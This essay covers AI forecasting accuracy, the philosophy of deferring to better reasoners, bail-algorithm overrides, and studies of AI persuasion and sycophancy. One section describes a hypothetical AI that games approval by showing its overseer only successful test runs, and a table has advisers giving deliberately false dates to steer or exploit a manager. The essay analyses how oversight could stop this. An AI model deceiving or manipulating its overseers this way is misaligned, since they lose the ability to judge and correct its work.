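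Long-range forecasts have hardly been possible to test either. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked their predictions over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in long-range forecasting. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. They gave 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10 per cent. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason.

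*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* offers some evidence that AI and human forecasters make the same errors. It found a correlation of 0.87 between the errors of language models and those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT's release, and suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. But the correlation is across only five categories of question, so the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true correlation that runs from slightly below zero to 0.99.

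### Forecasting AI itself

The clearest shared error is about AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. By the end of November, AI had helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15 per cent chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did.

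Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would catch up with them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Five months later, AI systems had roughly matched the superforecasters. AI may not have clearly won yet, but all three dates now look late.

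A single surprise proves little, because one in every twenty events with a 5 per cent chance should happen. Many surprises about AI may also have a common cause, such as models improving faster than people expected, and would then be little more evidence than one surprise. Some experts therefore expect the errors to even out later. Others think the usual method fails for AI, because good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works badly when a trend is about to produce things that have never happened. The second explanation seems more likely, because forecasters could see each year's misses and still forecast too low the next year.

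If it is right, AI forecasters are not epistemically efficient about AI, because an informed person could predict the direction of their errors. Correcting those errors is not easy. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that when an AI forecaster is asked to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress, it only raises all its AI-related estimates, without working out what those views imply.

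### Mathematics

Mathematical proofs can be checked without waiting for events or arguing over who had better information. In *AI #196*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people can rely on the result without following the reasoning or trusting Claude. AI has gone beyond the best earlier human work on this problem, but a proof involves no judgment about how people will behave, so it shows little about whether AI can judge an election or a marriage.

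### Better forecasts without less bias

A forecaster can become more accurate by being less biased, having more information or being less noisy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) separates these effects in versions of a language model trained with different rewards for good forecasts. The version rewarded with the Brier score had the largest gain from information, another gained most from reduced bias, and a third owed a comparatively large part of its improvement to lower noise. An AI could therefore become more accurate than people while still sharing their biases.

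Speed and breadth could account for much of what AI forecasters have achieved so far. *Telling the Future* estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. Developers can also test a bot on past questions using only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and run it again. People can't be tested this way because they can't forget how an election turned out. None of this requires understanding how people go wrong. A bot could read every test report and predict that the hospital's booking system will be ready in week 22, without noticing that the manager's dates are always too early.

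Researchers could test for that understanding by showing a system people's forecasts and measuring whether it corrects them in the right direction. ForecastBench's market questions are fairly close to such a test, because the market price is the crowd's estimate, and a system that had spotted a regular error in that estimate could do better by correcting the error. Cassi's system may have done so, but 442 of the 527 entries made the estimate less accurate.

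## When to defer to a better reasoner

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human ones, and AI may soon be clearly ahead on some subjects. Under Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, someone who disagrees with a better reasoner should adopt its opinion whenever feasible. The EA Forum calls this principle a heuristic, which means it can fail in particular cases.

The principle leaves two problems open. A less accurate person may still know something useful, so it isn't obvious that they should drop their own opinion. They may also be unable to tell which reasoner is better. Philosophers have long debated both problems in the case of human experts.

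### Replacing your own reasons

Preemption is the view that an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it for political authority, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says you should defer this way only if you have judged, after careful thought, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working out the answer yourself. Even a satellite navigation system can be an authority in this sense.

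Raz supported preemption with a track-record argument about buying and selling shares. Someone who usually follows a better adviser, but sometimes goes their own way, will do worse overall than someone who always follows. Suppose an adviser answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70 per cent correctly, and your mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. Out of 100 questions, the results will be roughly these:

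| | Questions | Adviser right | You right | Chance that the adviser is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You agree | 66 | 63 | 63 | 95% |
| You disagree | 34 | 27 | 7 | 79% |

You will get 90 answers right if you always follow the adviser, but only 80 if you keep your own answer in a random half of your disagreements.

Your opinion never changes which answer you should choose, but it should change how sure you are. Someone who had discarded their own view would be 90 per cent confident every time, when 95 per cent would be more accurate if they had agreed with the authority and 79 per cent if they had disagreed. This illustrates an objection in Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), which argues that preemption gives bad results when a person and an authority already share a belief. Their agreement is evidence that the belief is right, and preemption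 ignores it. The loss is small in this example. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.090 for the person who discards their view and 0.084 for the person who uses it.

Confidence matters more when you can suspend judgment. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren accepts that authorities give us preemptive reasons but rejects Zagzebski's explanation of why. An investor must either sell a share or keep it, but a believer can also suspend judgment, and Keren thinks this is sometimes the better response to disagreeing with an expert. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, so you will still do best by believing when the authority believes and suspending judgment when the authority does.

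The example shows a gap in this reply. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses five, and no answer scores zero. The adviser, who doesn't know your opinion, should answer everything, scoring 90 − 50 = 40 points. If you answer only when you and the adviser agree, you will score 63 − 15 = 48. You could make up the difference by telling the adviser your opinion and letting it decide, but that still uses your opinion.

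Your view can even change which answer you should choose if you know which questions you are good at. If you are right 95 per cent of the time on one recognisable kind of question, you will be right in 68 per cent of your disagreements with the adviser about it. Agreement from others can also change it. If two friends are as accurate as you, make unrelated mistakes and also disagree with the adviser, the three of you will be right 59 per cent of the time. In practice, friends often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

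### Evidence the expert has already counted

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption without relying on track records. His example is a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events must either be simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that he was wrong, but Einstein had such experiences too and had already taken them into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the better judgment.

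Grundmann's argument requires that Sara have no reason to think she has evidence Einstein lacked, that the question fall within his expertise, and that the evidence support only one reasonable answer. The 90 and 70 per cent example violates the first condition, because your answer can improve on the adviser's only if it contains something new. Much of the dispute about preemption is therefore about whether the weaker party knows something the stronger one doesn't, as the hospital manager does when she knows that her engineer is leaving.

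Jennifer Lackey objects that if an authority's judgment preempts your own reasons, you have no basis for rejecting even absurd advice, such as a doctor's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski thinks that you can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann replies that you can't do this using the reasons that the doctor's authority has set aside. He compares those reasons to an object's red appearance under a red lamp, which is no evidence of the object's colour once you know about the lamp.

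But Grundmann thinks you can use evidence from outside the doctor's field, such as what other doctors say. He also warns that true statements can sound absurd. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer and lifted evenly, it would be 1.9 metres (12 divided by 2π) off the ground, though most people guess that the gap would be almost zero. A reasoner far better than us would presumably produce many such surprises, so rejecting whatever sounds absurd would discard some of its most useful advice.

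That argument is much weaker when you aren't sure that the adviser is an expert. Grundmann concedes that weak evidence of expertise only partly undermines your own reasons, and that you may then reject a judgment because it is absurd. This exception may cover most cases involving an unfamiliar AI system.

### Weighing the AI's judgment with your own

On the total evidence view, an authority's judgment is a strong reason to weigh alongside your own reasons. Dormandy argues that adding your reasons to an authority's, if you do it properly, can lead to the truth at least as well as replacing your reasons with the authority's.

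Benjamin Lange applies this view to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He thinks that AI makes the usual problems with preemption worse. Users who see a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has considered everything they know. Systems that choose what people read can also reinforce trust in themselves without anyone noticing. And when an AI gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who adopts it gives up a set of reasons and gets none in return. Lange therefore proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

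- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange argues that these conditions would help experts keep their skills, because experts would have to stay alert enough to notice when one applies. He also thinks few current systems would qualify for deference, though some medical imaging tools come close.

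The rule is nearer to preemption than its name suggests. If none of the four situations arises, the user simply defers, and two of the four resemble exceptions that Grundmann already allows. A fuller version of the total evidence view would say how much weight your own judgment should get. For numerical estimates, there is a formula. Let a be the typical size of the AI's errors, h the typical size of the human's, and r the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If neither estimate is biased, the most accurate blend has:

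weight on the human = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

Suppose a manager wants to know when some equipment will arrive. The AI is typically wrong by 5 days and she is typically wrong by 10. The AI estimates 60 days and she estimates 50.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Weight on the manager | Best combined estimate (days) | Typical error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 58 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 58.75 | 4.8 |
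| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 63.3 | 4.5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, preemption is right, because the manager's estimate adds nothing to the AI's. Below 0.5, the total evidence view is right, and she should move the AI's estimate a little towards her own. Above 0.5, the manager mostly makes the AI's mistakes on a larger scale. Her low figure then suggests that the AI's is also too low, so the best estimate is higher than the AI's, an adjustment that neither view of deference supports.

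The human's estimate deserves no weight when the correlation between the two errors, r, equals a/h, the AI's typical error divided by the human's. This threshold falls as the AI improves. If the AI's typical error were 1 day and the manager's were 10, her estimate would add nothing at a correlation of 0.1. Even if their errors were uncorrelated, her estimate would deserve only about 1 per cent of the weight, and including it would cut the typical error from 1 day to 0.995. So for a superintelligence, the two views would give nearly the same advice, except where people had facts that it lacked.

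Weighing is also easy to do badly. If the errors are unrelated, any weight above 0.4 on the manager makes the blend worse than the AI alone, and equal weights give a typical error of 5.6 days. Something similar may have happened when researchers averaged an investor's ranking of new products with a better one from an AI and got a ranking worse than the AI's. Preemption at least requires no calculation, whereas choosing good weights depends on the size of one's own errors and their correlation with the AI's. People rarely know the first, let alone the second.

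### Keeping the habit of judging

Accuracy may not be the only consideration. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that people who hand practical decisions to AI will lose the ability to make them. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that good judgment comes from practice and that exercising it is part of living well. Their worry rests on a duty to reason for ourselves as much as we can, which seems to conflict with Bostrom's principle.

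One proposed compromise, called epistemic heed, is to reason for yourself as far as possible while paying close attention to what a superintelligence concludes. You form your own judgment, then compare it with the AI's answer and reasons. Where they differ, you take the AI's superiority seriously and usually lean toward its answer.

One objection is that thinking about a question first wastes effort if the superintelligence is right, because it doesn't improve the answer. Defenders of heed reply that people walk to places they could reach faster by car because walking is good for them. This comparison works for decisions that mainly affect the person making them. It's less convincing for a doctor choosing whom to test for a heart attack, because the doctor benefits from the practice but a mistake harms the patient.

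Heed has a more practical advantage. A manager who writes down her own date before seeing the AI's avoids copying its errors, which lowers r and makes her estimate more useful. If she looks at the AI's date first, her own may add nothing.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges who see an algorithm's recommendation are a real test of whether people know when to trust their own judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020 in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

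A judge may override an algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged the defendant, or because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 85 per cent it rated safest. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would have the same rate of missed court dates and rearrests as the algorithm. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, they used the almost random assignment of cases to judges, much as in the earlier New York studies.

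On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The better judges resembled the others in politics, years of experience and personal background, except that far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts that the algorithm had. The better judges did better than this model of themselves, so their extra information was helping them, whereas the others did worse than the model because theirs was mostly adding noise.

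The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug problems and whether defendants could afford bail.

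These results pose a problem for Lange's fourth condition. Judges of both kinds saw facts that the algorithm had not considered, and in most cases acting on those facts made things worse. Strict preemption would have helped nine judges in ten but wasted the skill of the tenth. The researchers' estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, so they could not tell those judges to keep overriding the algorithm. A judge would need a long record of her own overrides to find out whether she was one of them, and feeling that she had noticed something would not be enough.

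Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that when the AI was better than the people at a task, teams of people and AI usually did worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the teams usually did better than either alone. People who were better at the task were probably also better at noticing when the AI was wrong, which may explain the difference.

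Too much deference can also be harmful. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. People may follow advice without believing it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed the official advice is harder to blame if things go wrong.

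### Recognising the better reasoner

All of these rules assume that you know roughly how accurate the AI is. Courts can count missed hearings, but many important questions have no answer that anyone can look up. People who reason less well than the AI then need indirect evidence, and most kinds of it are easy to misread.

We can naturally infer a reasoner's skill on questions we can't check from its answers to related questions we can, but it is often hard to know whether both kinds of question need the same abilities. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn against assuming that success at one task shows general competence. For example, an AI that detects pneumonia in chest scans may be poor at recognising rarer diseases in the same scans. The inference would be safer with a human doctor, because we know something about which skills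 people tend to have together.

Agreement among advisers helps only as far as their errors are independent. Averaging ten estimates with independent errors cuts the typical error by 68 per cent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 9 per cent. AI systems that learned from much the same text could easily have errors this correlated, so asking ten of them may be little better than asking one.

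People can also look for reasons to doubt the AI's answer, but this is hard. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 two-option questions each, on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw answers from GPT-4, which they knew were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also got a list of research suggestions from the model.

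GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. After hours of research, participants scored 74 per cent without its suggestions and 73 per cent with them, so they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. After the research, they were also more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation, including one who concluded that "AI was correct" because nothing had specifically disputed its answer.

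Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it, may also have contributed. But some increase in confidence was reasonable. Suppose a search finds no contradiction for 90 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If you start out 75 per cent confident, finding none should raise your confidence to about 77 per cent, even if the answer is wrong. The accuracy result is more telling, because it shows that the research gave people almost no ability to pick out the AI's mistakes. The participants weren't experts, and specialists might do better. But the model was from 2023, and a stronger model's mistakes would probably be harder to find.

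An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, had looked more hopeful, because people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from the test of factual knowledge, they found that people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred. This is a sensible way to use a better adviser, and it helps while people are still stronger than the model on some questions. But it doesn't involve judging the model's arguments, and it stops helping once the model knows everything they know.

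Reasoning models show users steps that look like an expert's working. Lack and colleagues argue that this makes an AI seem more like a thinking person, and that people who already believe machines are precise and superior then find it natural to defer. The displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary of them. In one study they cite, some explanations of an AI's medical advice contradicted known facts, and a few readers concluded that the model "must know something I don't". In another, on skin diseases, explanations increased automation bias among the public, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better.

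Lack and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and they say that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. They recommend that developers discourage people from asking AI for its reasons. This seems too strong, because reasons sometimes let people check the answer. Few people could quickly say whether 8,051 is prime, but if an AI says that it is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would work in the same way. Reasons of this kind let a weaker judge recognise a better answer, however the AI arrived at it. A fluent account of how a war would have gone can't be checked this way, so its appearance of careful reasoning is almost no evidence that the AI reasons better.

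Lack and colleagues prefer the standard that medicine uses for drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better. An AI could earn deference the same way, through trials that measure whether people who follow its advice get better results. Trials can address some questions that forecasting contests can't, such as which treatment to choose, but they still require an outcome that people can observe and agree to call better.

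### Deferring on facts and on values

That requirement is a particular problem for values. Like the surgeon in the earlier example, an AI may know better than a patient how often a knee operation succeeds, but not whether it is worth having. One patient might accept it at a 75 per cent chance of success, while another, who hates hospitals and rarely walks far, might want 95 per cent. The AI's estimate can't show that either is mistaken.

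The two questions can often go to different decision-makers. Angelova and colleagues' method suggests how this might work for bail. The community, through its laws and courts, decides how many defendants to release, based on how it weighs freedom against missed hearings. The algorithm picks the defendants who are safest to release. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people can argue for a higher release rate without claiming to predict behaviour better than the algorithm.

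Facts and values aren't always easy to separate. Someone has to decide what counts as a bad outcome before anyone can predict one, and that decision depends on values. Many disputes about values also involve facts. If a patient refuses an operation because he thinks recovery takes a year, when it takes six weeks, the AI can correct him without challenging his values.

Zagzebski goes further and argues that people can take moral beliefs on authority for the same reasons as other beliefs. She says that testimony can give us moral beliefs but not moral understanding, though other people can help us understand. Some philosophers reply that even if another person is a better moral reasoner, adopting their moral views on trust undermines our autonomy. Both sides can accept that some people judge moral questions better than others, but they disagree about whether getting the right answer is all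 that matters.

This dispute matters for Bostrom's principle because he proposes it while discussing how to choose a superintelligence's values. He is asking people to defer in an area where they have no track record to consult.

Zagzebski's second condition for authority suggests a partial substitute. It requires that believing what the authority believes is more likely to give you a belief that survives your own careful reflection than working it out yourself. An AI might tell the woman who plays a slot machine every Friday that she would be happier spending the evening with her sister. She could try it for a few months, think it over and see whether she still agreed. If the AI's advice kept passing this test, she would have some reason to trust it on similar matters. The test works only if the AI doesn't shape her reflection, which it might be able to do if it could predict her reactions.

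## An adviser that knows our biases but has other aims

If an AI could predict how the woman at the slot machine would think over its advice, it could use that ability to correct her errors or to exploit them, depending on its aims.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's abilities do not determine its goals. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar Danaher has some sympathy with the objection that, if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being would be more likely to discover them and act on them. Intelligence would plausibly help a being discover such truths, but it doesn't follow that the being would act on them, since most fraudsters know that fraud is wrong. Even a moral adviser might lie if it concluded that a lie would do more good.

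Suppose the hospital manager thinks her project will take 14 weeks, and she moves her estimate only halfway towards any date an adviser gives her. Three advisers know about this habit and know that the system will be ready in week 22.

| What the adviser wants | Date it gives | Date she settles on |
|---|---|---|
| To say what it believes | 22 | 18 |
| Her to end up with the right date | 30 | 22 |
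| Her to promise an early date, so that the hospital doesn't cancel | 16 | 15 |

The honest adviser leaves her four weeks off. The second gives her a true belief by telling her something false, which would mislead her badly if she began to trust that adviser completely. The third uses her habit against her. An honest adviser could do better by saying 22 and showing her how far her earlier dates had fallen short, so she could correct the habit herself.

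### How an AI could win approval it doesn't deserve

Many writers on AI safety worry that an AI could mislead its overseers, the people who check its work and decide whether to approve it. Suppose an AI builds a booking system, and its training has left it aiming for approval whether or not the system works. The system fails in 20 of 100 trial runs. The AI has noticed that the manager overseeing it asks what is finished but rarely what went wrong, so it shows her only ten successful runs. Everything it tells her is true, but she approves a system she would have rejected if she had seen all 100 runs.

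Each step of this story needs an assumption:

| Step | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI aims for approval rather than sound work | Training has given it an aim that differs from the overseers' | Training that gives it their aims |
| It predicts how they will misjudge | Their errors are regular, and it has seen enough of their decisions | Errors that are mostly noise, or reviewers who change often |
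| It chooses what to show them | It controls most of the evidence they see | Overseers who pick the evidence themselves |
| They approve | They don't allow for its selection | A rule against approving without the full record |
| They would have refused on reflection, but too late | Nobody can easily undo the approval | A trial period, or a way to switch the system off |

The third step looks easiest to break in this example. If the manager picked ten of the 100 runs at random, she would see at least one failure about nine times in ten. She would need records that the AI could not alter and enough time to understand the runs she picked. Both become harder to arrange as an AI's work grows longer and more technical.

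GPT-5 was poor at predicting which decision problems would produce biased choices, so it probably could not have planned such a deception reliably. But the second step may need less insight than it seems to. An AI that developers rewarded for approvals could learn by trial and error which reports get approved, without understanding why people fall for them.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

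The best-known evidence that AI can correct mistaken beliefs comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy believers' minds had failed because the counterevidence was not convincing enough and did not address each person's own reasons. In their experiments with 2,190 believers, summarised in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, each person described a conspiracy theory and the evidence they thought supported it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over several exchanges. Belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false.

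After talking to a chatbot, participants believed their conspiracy theories less strongly, but most still believed them, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told the magazine that the needs drawing people to such theories remained, and compared the theories to junk food that leaves people hungry.

Later studies have looked at whether the conversations work because people think of a machine as neutral and defer to it, rather than because the evidence persuades them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect remained when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots work on health conspiracies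 despite being perceived as AI. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to antisemitic theories, which have a long history and deep religious and ethnic ties. That study shares several researchers with the original one, so it is less independent than the health study.

Some of the effect could also come from how researchers measured belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that people in the original experiment rated their belief just after explaining the evidence for it. Doing so might have made them briefly more confident, so their ratings would have fallen later anyway. To address this, *Just the Facts* has some people rate their belief before they explain it, and has others talk to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. It also replaces the conversation with a single message for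 some people, to test whether the exchange matters. These are the right comparisons, because a fall in the unrelated group would show how much belief drops without any argument against it.

The AI needed to know a lot about the moon landings or the Kennedy assassination and answer the particular points that the person raised, but it did not need to identify anyone's bias to produce the effect, whatever its exact size. Other research has found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so its ability to persuade does not depend on its claims being true.

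### Political persuasion and accuracy

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model trying to move them towards a chosen position, then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

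The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations moved opinion more than a single 200-word written message did, by 41 per cent for one model and 52 per cent for another. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the change.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two methods that rely more on psychology did worse than the plain instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws people into talking about their own experiences.

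The researchers also tried tailoring the arguments to each person. Some models saw the participant's opinion and reasons for it, and others were trained using these plus details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added only 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. This is some evidence against the idea that AI persuades by finding each person's weak spots. But the models had no record of each person's past misjudgments, which an AI would need to find those weak spots well.

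The number of factual claims mattered much more. Each additional claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences between the versions that the study tested. Fact-checking by an AI, which the researchers compared with professionals' ratings, showed that 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not. The most persuasive versions were usually less accurate, as the first two rows of this table show:

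| Change to the AI | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations | +0.3 (not clear) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7 (not clear) | −2.5 |

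The last row suggests that false claims did not make the AI more persuasive. Persuasion did not rise with the number of false claims once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, so the false ones seem to be a by-product of making more claims. The third row shows that a developer can improve accuracy without losing persuasion, so the trade-off seen in these models is not inevitable. But a developer who cared only about persuasion would have had no reason to prefer the accurate version. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 29.7 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average version.

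The second row also describes the closest thing in the study to an AI that learns what persuades people. The second model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tended to change minds, and it picked the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With this help, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

### Against the best human persuaders

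In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI and skilled people tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

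| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual persuader in the first four rows did better than the AI. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it lost its lead and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

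In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

So the effect came mostly from supplying claims, and very little from exploiting the biases of particular people. It is less clear whether the effect relied on a bias that people share. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making many claims is persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that convinces a given person, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Someone who listens carefully could be persuaded in either of the first two ways. The third is a shortcut that an adviser with other aims could abuse, but we can't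 tell from the data which explanation is right.

People were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that the persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of inaccurate claims (0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well. Much of this is ignorance rather than bias, because few people can check dozens of claims about housing policy in 15 minutes. An AI could exploit it without knowing any psychology.

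*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested arguments about the American minimum wage and university fees for undocumented students, and found that telling models to use facts had uneven effects. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on opinion and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information have been less effective at getting people to act politically.

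These experiments are only partial evidence about overseers. The participants were paid volunteers whose opinions had no consequences for them, and the AI was following instructions instead of pursuing an aim of its own. Overseers should know more about the subject, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. That is reassuring for elections held long after a conversation, but less so for approvals, because the persuasion only has to last until the overseer decides.

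### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a milder failure, in which an AI tells users what they want to hear. It can result from training that rewards agreement, without any plan or hidden goal. A scheming adviser would lead the manager towards its own preferred date, but a sycophantic one would confirm hers, leaving her still wrong and more confident.

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, August 2026) examined how a user's biased reasoning affects an AI's judgment. The study gave eight models decision problems designed to reveal nine biases. Each model saw each problem on its own, then after a neutral message from a user, then after a message that showed a bias. The neutral message separates the effect of what the user said from the effect of simply having a conversation. The table gives the average size of the bias for four of the models, where 0 means none and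 1 is the maximum.

| Model | No message | After a neutral message | After a biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

In six of the eight models, a biased message left the AI more biased than when it had only the problem. Most of the increase came from having any message, biased or neutral. In most models, a biased message led to slightly less bias than a neutral one, perhaps because an obvious bias prompts the model to resist it. Users also did not pass on their specific biases. For example, a message that showed anchoring was no more likely to produce anchoring than a message that showed another bias.

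The exception was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, which was the only bias that increased in all eight models after a biased message. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that people express this bias simply by giving a date that is too early, so nothing alerts the model to it. The hospital manager's fourteen-week timeline is an example.

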